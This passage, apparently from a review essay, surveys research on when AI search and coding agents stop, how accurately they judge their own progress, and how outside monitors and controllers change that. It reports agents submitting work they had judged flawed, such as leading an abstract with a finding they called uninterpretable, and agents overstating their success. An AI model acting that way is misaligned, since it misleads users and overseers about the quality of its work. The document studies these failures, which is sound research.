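| Untrained | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| With worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

Early answers were usually wrong. The trained agents were right 8.4 per cent of the time when they answered without good evidence, compared with 31.6 per cent when they had it.

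Training nearly halved the share of early answers, but the calibration error hardly fell, because the trained agents became more reluctant to answer whether or not they had good evidence. Search-R1, the most cautious, answered without good evidence in only 22.6 per cent of its runs, but in another 18.7 per cent it found good evidence and gave no answer. Its calibration error of 0.319 was slightly worse than that of the untrained model with worked examples.

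A later paper on software documentation, discussed below, cites SeekBench for a much higher figure, with trained agents answering before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5 per cent of runs. Both figures come from SeekBench's original analysis. The 35.3 per cent is the share of all runs that ended in an answer without reaching state 2, and no trained agent exceeded 46.1 per cent. The 76.5 per cent comes from a separate analysis of when agents answered, which doesn't make clear what it is a percentage of. If it covers only runs that gave an answer, then fewer than half of all runs gave one, which is hard to reconcile with the agents' overall scores. The lower figure is safer to use because its definition is explicit.

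### Saying what is missing

SeekBench also labels what each reasoning step does. In a "state assessment", the agent summarizes the information it has so far, usually to identify something it still lacks. This is close to what the Nielsen Norman Group means by evaluating progress.

A step counts as grounded if the search results support every factual claim in it. The agent with worked examples grounded 28 per cent of its state assessments, a higher share than the trained agents. Search-R1 grounded only 12 per cent of its assessments even when it had good evidence, but it grounded 63 per cent of the steps in which it summarised what it had found. So agents often stated what they lacked without basing the statement on their search results.

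These percentages probably make the assessments look worse than they were. The labelling rules require explicit text in the results for each claim, and they mark a step as ungrounded if it makes no factual claim. "I still need the sixth chair's name" could be true and fail both rules, since a page rarely contains text stating that a name is missing. The low scores show that the results seldom supported the assessments directly, but they don't show how many assessments were false. To count the false ones, a researcher would have to check each claimed gap against everything the agent had found by then.

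### Accurate judgments that don't lead to stopping

SeekBench's rates come from agents built on a small 2024 model and answering short questions, so they don't indicate how often a current research product stops early. They do show that rewarding correct answers can make an agent more cautious without teaching it when to stop. It would take separate evidence to show whether that problem persists in larger models.

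*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested Search-R1 again, along with newer models, using a search tool that sometimes returned text from unrelated questions. The researchers asked the models, in a copy of the conversation, whether each result was useful. The models called the failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but most of them rarely stopped searching because of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions and chose to answer at that point on only one. When the researchers made it answer there, it got 114 right.

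The basic prompt didn't mention that searches were limited, which partly excuses this persistence. Claude Sonnet 5 did somewhat better because it was more likely to stop after a longer string of failures. But it still used up its budget on 45 per cent of the questions where it had judged five results in a row useless in a separate run.

Other settings led to the opposite fault, stopping too early. When the tool never worked, the open model Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97 per cent of questions with its reasoning mode on, compared with 11 per cent with it off. When the tool began working after two failures, the model with reasoning on had already answered 47 per cent of questions without seeing a real result, so giving up early looks sensible only if the tool stays broken. Search-R1 showed both faults when the tool never worked, answering after one or two searches on 27 per cent of questions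 and searching until its budget ran out on 45 per cent.

### Agents on 100 research tasks

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer tasks. They built 100 tasks from published science, giving the agent the state of a field and an unresolved problem but withholding the original researchers' findings. Seventy tasks were open-ended, and 30 had a measurable target. The agent had to work alone through six stages, from proposing a hypothesis to reviewing its own report. Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task once, and the 800 runs averaged 92 steps. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

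Experts read traces and developed a list of 45 failure types. A judging agent then looked for these in every run, with access to the code and data as well as the report. Five of them bear on stopping:

| Failure | What the agent does | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | Gives up at the first sign of difficulty | 16.1% |
| Shallow search | Stops reading with important literature unexamined | 54.9% |
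| Failure to re-plan | Continues along a dead end | 20.2% |
| Goal drift | Gradually strays from the original goal | 7.8% |
| Uncorrected self-awareness | Finds a serious flaw in its work and submits it anyway | 82.5% |

The clearest example of stopping early was Qwen3.7-Max, running in Claude Code. After about 65 seconds, it had proposed a hypothesis, rejected an alternative and described what would disprove its hypothesis. It then wrote "Stopping" and "Ready for your next instruction." It scored zero because it had run no experiment. It reported only the first stage as complete, so it doesn't seem to have mistaken a hypothesis for a finished study. It behaved as if a user were waiting to reply, which would have been reasonable in a chat.

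Claude Sonnet 5 finished the same task, simulating 400 farmers over 12 seasons and writing a complete paper. However, its main result followed from numbers it had chosen itself, as it noted in its own review, so the completed paper did not answer the question.

GLM-5.2 stopped searching too early when it needed data on the carbon footprint of argan oil. It found no figure for the energy used in pressing the oil, and a paywall blocked the most relevant paper. It then substituted values for rapeseed and coconut without trying the standard databases for such figures. Another agent continued for too long. Its first simulation gave a usable result, but the agent kept replacing the simulation with better ones until the harness ended the run with nothing submitted.

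In the most common failure, the agent assessed its work accurately but submitted it unchanged. In one run, the agent compared a simple forecasting model with a more complex one that had barely learned anything. In its review, the agent called the main finding "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with that finding.

The rates should be read with some caution. Fei and colleagues told the judging agent to find 25 to 40 issues in a typical run, and an automatic checker sent back reviews that listed too few, which could have encouraged doubtful findings. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, about 85 per cent of the judge's findings matched theirs, but the researchers don't report agreement for each type of failure. They also note that fixed limits on time and tokens may have caused some of the early stops.

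Fei and colleagues conclude that the models themselves lack a loop for checking and revising their work. Their design doesn't fully support this, because each model ran in only one harness and no harness required agents to fix flaws before submitting. Adding that requirement might change the result, but testing this would take separate experiments.

### Stopping at the first plausible page

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at why agents that update software documentation stop investigating. In this benchmark, an agent receives a project's files and either a code change or a report of missing documentation. It must decide whether the documentation needs an update and, if so, write it. Nobody tells it how many pages the change affects. The seven agents tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and the best scored 47.3 out of 100.

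The researchers used the agents' traces to find what caused the faults in 1,267 submissions. In 33.1 per cent, the agent had stopped before reaching the decisive evidence and made a plausible assumption instead. In 30.1 per cent, it had stopped looking after finding the first suitable page to edit. In 27.5 per cent, it had read relevant evidence but hadn't turned it into a complete list of what the update had to cover, which is the kind of list the checklist loop keeps.

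Liu and colleagues conclude that agents "lack a reliable stopping rule". One piece of evidence is that agents didn't take more tool actions on harder items (the correlation was only 0.03). They also found no clear link between the causes of failure and the length of a run, because an agent could stop investigating early and then spend a long time drafting. So counting steps or tokens would miss many early stops.

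Agents also misread failed searches. Some found no documentation for a feature and concluded that the project had left the feature undocumented on purpose, even though they had been asked to write the missing page. A research system that finds no name for a chair faces the same ambiguity.

Each agent attempted each item once, without internet access, so the rates may not apply to web research. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds documentation agents.

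### Lists of unknown length

The request for 20 chairs is unusually easy to check because the user supplies the list of bodies. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) uses requests without such a list, such as finding every semiconductor company that meets certain conditions. An agent that has found 14 companies doesn't know whether the full list has 14 names or 40, so it must estimate how many remain to judge its progress toward the goal. *DeepSearchQA* describes deciding when to stop as perhaps the most critical ability for such work. In its tests, Google's Gemini Deep Research agent became more accurate as the researchers allowed it more attempts. The extra effort helped, but this result doesn't show whether the agent stopped too soon on any one attempt, since badly worded searches can also produce an incomplete list.

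*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) tries to separate these causes by having a model read each trace alongside the correct answer. The model labels each run as a success or as one of four failures, which include stopping prematurely, using poor queries and wasting steps on irrelevant pages. Because each run gets only one label, the model has to choose between causes that often occur together. For example, an agent may well stop early because its poor queries returned nothing.

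Stronger systems still seem to overestimate how complete their results are. In SeekerGym, a test that Curation Labs published with Google DeepMind, the best system recovered less than half of the important information and still reported high confidence. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tended to settle on the first explanation it could defend and report it after one shallow pass.

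An agent that answers early may already know the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* found that agents could answer up to 44.5 per cent of the questions in BrowseComp, the search test that Anthropic analysed, without using any tools. Such an agent may need only one search to confirm its answer, so a short run on this kind of test doesn't necessarily show poor judgment.

### What the definitions make of an early stop

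If the self-stopping loop reports 14 names when it could have found 17, it may have miscounted, stopped despite detecting that names were missing, or never checked.

| What happened before it stopped | Tools in a loop | Evaluates progress, if that needs goal comparison | Persistent goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It miscounted and believed it had all 20 | Agent | Agent that judges badly | Dropped properly, on a false belief |
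| It noted six missing names and reported anyway | Agent | Agent | Dropped without believing it was achieved or impossible |
| It never checked | Agent | Not an agent | Dropped without believing it was achieved or impossible |

Willison's definition counts all three as agents, and Everitt and colleagues' ratio would be 0.8 for each because the reports are identical. SeekBench's measure of early answers wouldn't distinguish between them either, because it compares the answer with the evidence and doesn't account for what the agent believed.

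The second case is the difficult one for the Nielsen Norman Group's definition, which lists evaluating progress and deciding the next step as two separate requirements, because this agent meets both. The Qwen agent that stopped after its hypothesis and the one that called its own finding uninterpretable are similar. To exclude them, the definition would have to require that the evaluation *influence* the decision. Researchers can test for that. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* compared runs at the same step to see whether an agent was more likely to stop if it had judged every result so far useless than if it had judged an earlier one useful. For the 20 chairs, an equivalent test would compare runs that had each made 20 searches to see whether the loop was more likely to continue when its own count showed more names missing.

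## What happens when a progress check is added to a research agent

Adding a progress check to an agent is one way to find out whether it needed one. Suppose an engineer gives the self-stopping loop a record of missing names. If its reports improve from 14 names to 17, the model was probably not tracking the missing names, or was tracking them badly. If the reports stay the same, the model may already have been tracking those names in its reasoning, or the new check may be a poor one.

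Since October 2025, several groups have run experiments of this kind. Some trained a model to judge when it had enough information, while others changed only the harness.

### Training a model to stop

Rewarding correct answers had left SeekBench's agents answering without good evidence in about a third of runs. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained the stopping decision directly. In their main experiment, one language model put questions to a simulated patient, and a second model decided after each answer whether to continue or stop. Once it stopped, an outside model made a diagnosis from the conversation so far. The researchers built the training examples in four steps:

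1. Cut each conversation after every answer and ask the diagnostic model for 50 diagnoses at each cut. The share that are correct is the success rate at that point.
2. Find a question whose answer raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. Label the conversation up to that answer "stop".
3. Have GPT-4o replace that last question with a different one, and repeat until the success rate is below 30 per cent. Label this version "continue".
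4. Have GPT-4o write an explanation for each label, and train the stopping model on the explanations and labels together.

The two conversations in a pair are equally long and differ only in the last exchange, so the model can't tell them apart by length. For one of the 20 public bodies, a pair might be two transcripts of three searches each. The last search returns the current board page in one transcript and a history of the body in the other. After ordinary training on the same number of examples, without such pairs, the model became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said.

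Liu and colleagues define the right stopping point by weighing the quality of an answer against the time it takes:

max_π E[ Σ γ^t · 1{a_t = terminate} · r(x, y_t) ]

Here π is the stopping policy and a_t is its choice after step t. The term in braces is 1 at the step where the policy stops and 0 at every other step, so only the answer given when it stops counts. The function r scores y_t, the answer to problem x at that step, and γ, which is at most 1, makes later answers worth less.

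Suppose r is the share of the 20 names that appear in the report, and a loop has found 14 names after 20 searches, 17 after 30, and still 17 after 42. With γ = 0.99, stopping at those points scores 0.57, 0.63 and 0.56, so 30 searches is the best of the three. With γ = 0.97, each search lowers the score more, and stopping after 20 searches (0.38) scores higher than stopping after 30 (0.34). An agent that reports 14 names may therefore have stopped at the right time for a user in a hurry.

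The outside model diagnosed more accurately with the trained model than with a fixed rule that stopped after the same average number of questions. The untrained model and the ordinarily trained one did about as well as such a rule. On skin conditions, which the training had not covered, the trained model's advantage was smaller, and the other two did worse than the fixed rule.

The evidence for the matched pairs is stronger than the evidence for the explanations. On 102 conversations held back from training, the untrained model chose correctly between stopping and continuing 56.7 per cent of the time. Training on pairs raised this to 84.9 per cent, but adding the explanations lowered it to 66.3 per cent. The researchers argue that explanations still help the model generalise, because a simple classifier did better using the internal activity of the model trained with explanations, but they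 tested that classifier on only about 30 conversations.

*AgentCPM-Report* (2026) tackles the same problem for long reports, which have no single correct answer. Its agent writes a draft from a short outline, rereads it, and then either expands one section with new searches or finishes. The researchers used example runs from a large teacher model, Qwen3-235B, to train a model with 8 billion parameters. They found that large models "cannot reliably determine when to stop", so instead of letting the teacher decide, the harness made it keep expanding each report, up to 12 times. An automatic judge scored the drafts, and the researchers cut each run at the highest-scoring draft and labelled that as the stopping point.

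Cutting the runs this way raised the smaller model's score on 100 research tasks only slightly, from 45.80 to 46.73. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 50.11, and the average number of expansions grew from 4.4 to 8.6. When the researchers forced the finished model to make a set number of expansions, from 0 to 15, quality levelled off at around nine. The model was clearly stopping too soon before reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether the finished model can distinguish reports that need four expansions from those that need twelve, since always making nine might work about as well.

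### Writing down what would be enough

An engineer can also make an agent state its requirements before it searches. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at the software company Salesforce to prepare sales staff for customer meetings. Before any search, the system writes an outline of sub-questions and checks it for gaps, so that the report doesn't drift toward whatever is easiest to find. A planner then turns the outline into steps and gives each one to an agent.

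Each agent first writes down what it must collect. For a step about Japan's elderly population, the criteria included the number of people aged 65 and over in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050, their share of the population, and the growth rate for each decade. The figures had to come from three named organisations, and the agent had to note any disagreement between them. The agent then searches until it judges it has met its criteria. The planner compares the results with the outline and can add steps, but only for a fixed number of rounds.

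The researchers tested the system on ten customer accounts, using a checklist of 124 questions that a useful report should answer. With GPT-4.1, 82.1 per cent of the answers were detailed enough to use with few or no additions. Without the written criteria, the share fell to 73.7 per cent.

Criteria such as "a current name for each body, with a source" would stop an agent from settling for 14 names. Like VeriTrace's rule, though, they work for the three unpublished names only if a failed search can count as a result. The criteria for the Japanese population figures don't allow that.

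*RE-TRAC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a written record to improve the agent's next attempt. The researchers first asked GPT-5 to classify failed runs by three models on BrowseComp. In 83 to 93 per cent of these runs, depending on the model, the agent planned to follow a lead but never did. This doesn't show that the neglected leads caused the failures, because an agent that finds the answer early will also leave leads unexplored, and the researchers didn't report the figure for successful runs.

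In this method, the agent makes a first attempt in the usual way and then writes a structured summary of its best answer so far, the evidence, whether it has verified each source, and what remains uncertain. The version for stronger models also lists failed attempts, leads it never followed, and possibilities it ruled out without good reason. The next attempt starts from the question and this summary instead of the full transcript. After eight attempts, the harness takes the last answer.

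The summary affects where the agent searches, but it can't end the run early, because the number of attempts is fixed. It can also mislead the model, which in early trials relied on it too much and kept following the same path. The researchers then told the model that the summary might be wrong and could be ignored. With this instruction, OpenAI's o3 got 71.7 per cent of 300 questions right after eight rounds, compared with 68.9 per cent without it.

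A model that searches well may still write poor summaries. The researchers' 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.0 per cent with its own summaries and 38.5 per cent with summaries written by a larger model, GLM-4.7. Their 30-billion-parameter model scored no higher with GLM-4.7's summaries than with its own.

### Watching the search from outside

In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) added a controller that follows an agent's run. They first interrupted copies of runs by seven agents to see what each agent could have answered at that point. Most agents came close to their final accuracy after several rounds but continued for many more, and their searches increasingly returned documents they had already seen.

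The controller uses four signals:

- **Novelty** is the share of the documents from the latest search that the agent has not seen before.
- **Query diversity** is how much the latest query differs from the one before it.
- **Coverage** is how many of the question's requirements the agent has satisfied, counting a partly satisfied one as half.
- **Similarity to the question** shows whether the search has drifted off the topic.

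If a fourth search for a missing chair returns five pages and the agent has already seen four of them, novelty is 0.2. After each round, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the signals and their recent history. It can let the agent continue, make it stop and answer, or intervene. When it intervenes, another call to the same model works out why the search is stuck and adds a new query to the agent's history.

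On the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, five of the seven agents answered more questions correctly while searching less:

| Agent | Correct without controller | Correct with controller | Searches without | Searches with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Report | 11.7% | 12.0% | 14.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 23.0% | 26.4% | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| AgentCPM-Explore | 30.5% | 29.7% | 29.6 | 21.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 32.0% | 34.9% | 50.3 | 36.8 |
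| ReAct | 35.7% | 39.1% | 35.3 | 25.4 |
| Tongyi | 37.9% | 47.9% | 77.8 | 33.6 |
| WebWeaver | 47.8% | 51.3% | 75.0 | 50.7 |

AgentCPM-Report, the report writer trained to stop at the best draft, tended to stop too early on these short factual questions, so its training on when to stop apparently didn't carry over to a different kind of task.

Novelty was more useful than coverage, although only coverage compares the results with the goal. Removing the novelty signal lowered WebWeaver's accuracy from 51.3 to 43.2 per cent, while removing coverage left it almost unchanged at 51.8 per cent. On two other sets of questions, where a language model had to work out the requirements itself, the controller generally did better without coverage. These comparisons slightly exaggerate the value of novelty, because the controllers without it also stopped the agents much sooner. Still, they suggest that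 monitoring the rate of progress, as Carver and Scheier's second loop does, can be more practical than using a checklist when the requirements are uncertain.

Some runs show what the controller adds and where it fails. One question asked for an actress who went to prison with her husband over a play they had produced in the early 1970s. Alone, the agent searched for 89 rounds and gave no answer. With the controller, which suggested looking at Greece under the military junta, it had the right name after 13 rounds. In another run, the controller stopped the agent after it had found the right film but before it had settled on it, and the final answer didn't name the film. In a third, the agent had the right actor but kept looking for a director's university, which none of the available documents mentioned. The controller suggested new angles for about 30 rounds before stopping the search.

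*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* puts the check after the agent reports that it has finished. The agent, running on GPT-5.5, was trying to improve a model of how much land burns in wildfires. A monitor program launched the agent, waited for it to go idle with its result files complete, then sent a summary of the evidence to a judge, another copy of GPT-5.5. Depending on the verdict, the monitor could leave the agent alone, correct it or reopen the run. The researchers argue that a prompt can't do this job because it has no further effect once the agent has stopped. Developers of long coding runs use separate evaluators for a similar reason.

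The monitor prevented the agent from stopping in two logged cases. In one, the agent tried to finish with a change whose benefit was too small to distinguish from noise. In the other, the agent had to try more combinations but found no better model and kept the original, which may have been the right result.

The judge also had a better measure of success than the agent. Two versions of the fire model had almost the same overall score, 0.6774 and 0.6767, but the higher-scoring one did much worse in northern forests, where its regional score fell by 0.086. The judge rejected that version. An agent using only the overall score would have assessed its progress correctly by that measure and still chosen the wrong version. This is the clearest result in the study, but it comes from a single run.

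An added progress check can also work poorly. The system in *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) stops when another round of checking hardly changes its beliefs. In 36 of 40 runs, it halted after one round because the simulated reply to its request for clarification contained nothing new. The check treated a lack of new information as completion, and 77.5 per cent of runs ended with more than 30 per cent of the claims unresolved. A fixed rule of one round did only slightly worse, at 87.5 per cent. Always running three rounds still left too many claims unresolved in 85 per cent of runs, and it took more than twice as many model calls.

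### Better judgment or more searching?

A check that stops an agent from finishing early usually makes it search more, and the extra searching could explain the improvement. In Choubey and colleagues' experiment, the version with written criteria made 417 tool calls, about 45 per cent more than the 288 made by the version without them, so it had more material to work with.

Another version of the same system kept the written criteria but ran its steps one after another, passing all earlier results along. It made 480 calls, yet only 76.4 per cent of its answers were detailed enough to use. The number of calls therefore can't fully explain the benefit, but it's still unclear how much came from the criteria, because the researchers never gave the version without the criteria an extra 129 calls.

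Giving agents an equal allowance doesn't settle the question, since they may not use it all. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) describes a run in which Search-R1 was allowed six searches but stopped after two with the wrong date. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a plain ReAct agent reached 30.7 per cent accuracy with an allowance of 30 calls for each tool and didn't improve with more. An agent designed to take account of its budget rose from 29.8 per cent with an allowance of 3 to 37.4 per cent with 200. Both agents had the same limits, but the plain one hardly ever opened a page. The comparison shows that planning around a budget helps an agent use it, but not that the agent would do better if both made the same number of calls.

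| Study | What the comparison holds equal | Effort with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Average number of questions | The same on average |
| Zhu and colleagues | Number of attempts | About half the tokens and tool calls, measured with o3 |
| Soudani and colleagues | Nothing | Fewer searches for six of seven agents on BrowseComp-Plus |
| Choubey and colleagues | Nothing | About 45 per cent more tool calls |
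| *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* | Nothing | More work after each refused stop |

The medical experiment gives the clearest evidence about stopping, because the same model wrote the questions in every condition and only the stopping point varied. A fixed rule with the same average number of questions must stop too soon in some cases and too late in others, so doing better requires some ability to tell those cases apart.

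Zhu and colleagues compared their eight linked attempts with eight independent ones, from which the system chose an answer by vote or by the model's stated confidence. With GLM-4.7, the linked attempts reached 60.7 per cent, against 48 per cent for the best alternative. With o3, the difference was negligible. The main results give 69.8 per cent for the linked attempts and 69.0 for confidence-weighted voting, but a more detailed table gives 70.0 for the latter. The summaries did save o3 a lot of searching.

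### What an improvement reveals about the original loop

If a check improves results without more searching, that doesn't show that the original loop was bad at assessing progress. Soudani and colleagues' controller also suggested new searches. Those suggestions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while five of the seven agents ran on much smaller models. In the Greece example, the controller both judged that the old search was stuck and suggested a better one. ReAct and WebWeaver already ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a stronger model can't explain their gains of about 3.5 points each, though only WebWeaver's gain was statistically significant. Testing a controller that could continue or stop the search but not suggest queries would separate the value of the check from the value of the search ideas.

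Zhu and colleagues' method has a similar complication. Each new attempt begins with a short summary instead of a long transcript, which might help a model even if the summary didn't list any gaps.

An agent may also judge its progress correctly but fail to act on that judgment. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested this by writing the agent's judgments into its context at every step, with a running count of the searches it had judged useless. Only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved much, and it did so by stopping early whether or not the evidence justified it. An enforced rule can make an agent stop based on these judgments. But on several models, stating a budget produced as many correct answers as the enforced rule, even though those models were stopping at the deadline. An agent can therefore score higher without starting to act on its evidence.

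### Is the agent the model or the whole system?

In the medical experiment and *AgentCPM-Report*, a model learned through training to decide when to stop. The controller and the monitor leave the searching model unchanged and impose that decision from outside. The Salesforce system combines both approaches, because the harness requires written criteria but the model writes them and judges whether it has met them.

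Adding a progress check matters for any definition that requires an agent to evaluate its progress. Suppose the self-stopping loop writes a report with 14 names, and a monitor notices that six are missing and sends the report back. One could conclude that the loop and the monitor together are an agent, and also that the model inside the loop isn't one, because it would have stopped at 14.

Buyers and testers have good reason to prefer the first conclusion because they deal with the whole product. The Nielsen Norman Group likewise treats a model as only one component of an agent. The medical experiment makes it hard to identify the agent with a single model, because one model asked the questions and another decided when to stop.

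Training can also move a check from the harness into the model. *One Policy, Any Budget* trained a search agent with a scaffold that helped it ration its searches. In a worked example without the scaffold, the agent still rationed them well. If a definition of agency considered only the model, such training could turn a model that wasn't an agent into one, although a user might notice no difference.

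The second conclusion is more useful to someone choosing a model, because if the judgment belongs to the monitor, it does not move with the model to another product. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* uses "agent" for the inner system, and its argument depends on that system being unable to correct its own decision to stop.

The whole-system view also needs a boundary for what counts as the agent. A user who reads the 14 names and asks for the other six is doing the monitor's job, but few people would call that user part of the agent. A sensible boundary would include whatever runs without further help once the user has handed over the goal, such as a monitor or a controller, but not a user who steers the search.

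A fixed limit would also be inside the boundary, but a system with one can still use judgment. The search system in *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) stops when its model judges the evidence sufficient, or after 20 rounds. In each of its four main tests, it reached the limit on at most 4.7 per cent of queries, so the model's judgment nearly always ended the run. The model could still judge the evidence sufficient when it was incomplete.

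A definition meant to classify products is better applied to the whole system than to the model alone. A vendor who says that the *model* evaluates its progress is making a stronger claim, which a tester can check by removing the outside check and rerunning the same requests. Choubey and colleagues did much the same by removing the written criteria. GPT-4.1 then stopped after 288 tool calls instead of 417, so a good part of the system's persistence had come from having to write the criteria down.

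## How accurately agents judge their own success, and what a separate evaluator changes

A list of gaps shows an agent what is missing, but not whether it will fill them. Coding tasks are convenient for scoring an agent's forecasts of its own success, because tests it hasn't seen determine afterwards whether its code works.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change 107 lines across about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success:

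P(IS) = P(agent_M succeeds on t | I)

IS stands for "I succeed", M is the model, t is the task and I is the information the copy has. The researchers varied I. Before the work, the copy could read the program's files but couldn't run or change anything. During the work, it saw the run up to 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the steps. After the work, it saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In the last version, it saw the same patch but had to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

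| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Every average is too high except Claude's at the three-quarter mark, which is too low.

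### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's estimates are well calibrated if they match how often it succeeds. Of all the tasks to which it gives a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent should succeed. Researchers often sort the estimates into ten ranges and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ p_b × | acc(b) − conf(b) |

Here p_b is the share of estimates that fall in range b, acc(b) is the actual success rate in that range, and conf(b) is the average estimate in that range. For estimates made after the work, the error was 0.42 for GPT, 0.66 for Gemini and 0.37 for Claude, where 0 is perfect.

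Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates of success to attempts that succeed than to attempts that fail. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For estimates made after the work, GPT scored 0.58, Claude 0.55 and Gemini 0.51, all close to guessing.

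An agent can be well calibrated but unable to tell its successes from its failures, or the reverse. If GPT had said 35 per cent, its actual success rate, for every task, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have used the estimates to pick out the bad patches. If it had said 90 per cent for every success and 80 per cent for every failure, its calibration error would have been about 0.56, yet a user who accepted only patches rated above 85 per cent would have been right every time.

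A research system needs both discrimination and calibration. To choose which missing chair to look for next, the checklist loop needs only discrimination, because it just has to rank the bodies by how likely a search is to succeed. To decide whether the last three names are worth another search, it also needs calibration, because it has to weigh the probability of finding them against the effort of searching. A loop that inflates all its estimates will search for too long, even if it ranks the bodies perfectly.

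Seeing the finished patch didn't improve discrimination. All three models scored slightly higher before the work (0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude), though none of the differences is statistically significant with only 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. On one task, a copy put its chance of success at 45 per cent before the work because the solution needed an exact setting from the Chromium browser that it couldn't look up. Another copy gave 82 per cent after seeing a sensible-looking patch that turned out to fail.

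### Falling confidence during the work

Confidence fell during 71 per cent of GPT's runs and 97 per cent of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". It fell about as much when the agent was succeeding as when it was failing, so the drop was not a useful sign of failure. Claude's average estimate dropped slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

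If a harness had stopped every Claude run whose estimate fell below 20 per cent, it would have saved money on failures but also stopped many runs that went on to succeed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was only ten points from the true success rate. Its calibration looked much better than before the work began because it had lowered nearly all its estimates.

Gemini may be an exception, since its discrimination rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point. But it solved only 22 tasks, so a few different outcomes could have changed that score a lot.

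### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Telling the models to look for bugs lowered the calibration error for all three, to 0.30 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.24 for Claude. Another patch that failed was a small, tidy addition meant to make a program return an extra field. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 per cent chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the code further, noticed that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave it 25 per cent.

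For GPT, however, the instruction seems only to have lowered the reviewer's estimates overall. They fell by 11 points for good patches and 12 for bad ones, and discrimination didn't improve. Rescaling GPT's original estimates with a formula gave a calibration error of 0.01 without a second review. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones (18 points against 5, and 16 against 8), so those reviewers may have found real bugs. These differences weren't statistically significant either, and a bug-finding review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

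### Agents that estimate as they go

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempt 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, another set of software repairs, with a limit of 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the working agent itself estimated its chance of fixing the problem with the calls it had left. The researchers told it in the prompt that they were testing its estimates more than its code.

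For most models, the estimates did not improve as the agents got to know each task, although the researchers had expected them to. Only four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling the tasks they solved from the tasks they failed after submitting their work than after the first tool call. The Claude Sonnet models improved at first and then fell below their starting level. They quickly became confident on the tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence also rose gradually on the tasks they failed. All of them became more overconfident on average as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident. The models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

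In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts. Correct code earned $1, incorrect code cost $1, and each contract had an even chance of being one the model could fulfil. The models' decisions were nearly always consistent with their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to accept only about half the contracts and its profits rose, although it was no better at telling which ones it could fulfil. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

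By contrast, the search agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* called a source useless and kept querying it. The contract prompt made the model give its estimate and decision on the same line, so the two were easy to keep consistent. During a long search, a model may never state an estimate, and nothing requires it to reconsider whether to continue. A forecast probably affects the decision to stop more reliably if the harness asks for both together.

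### Judging the present and forecasting the end

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Eight models each performed the same 100 household tasks in simulated rooms, such as washing one's face and then eating bread. Before each action, the agent reported what its last step had changed, which of the task's requirements it had met so far, and which it expected to have met by the end. These reports correspond roughly to observation, goal comparison and forecast. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding, and the agent usually had to notice this from what it could see.

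The forecasts improved during a run, usually starting near complete success and falling toward the actual result. The reports of current progress became less accurate, and late in a run they were 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points too high, depending on the model. One agent ate an eggplant and reported with 96 per cent confidence that it had made progress on eating the bread.

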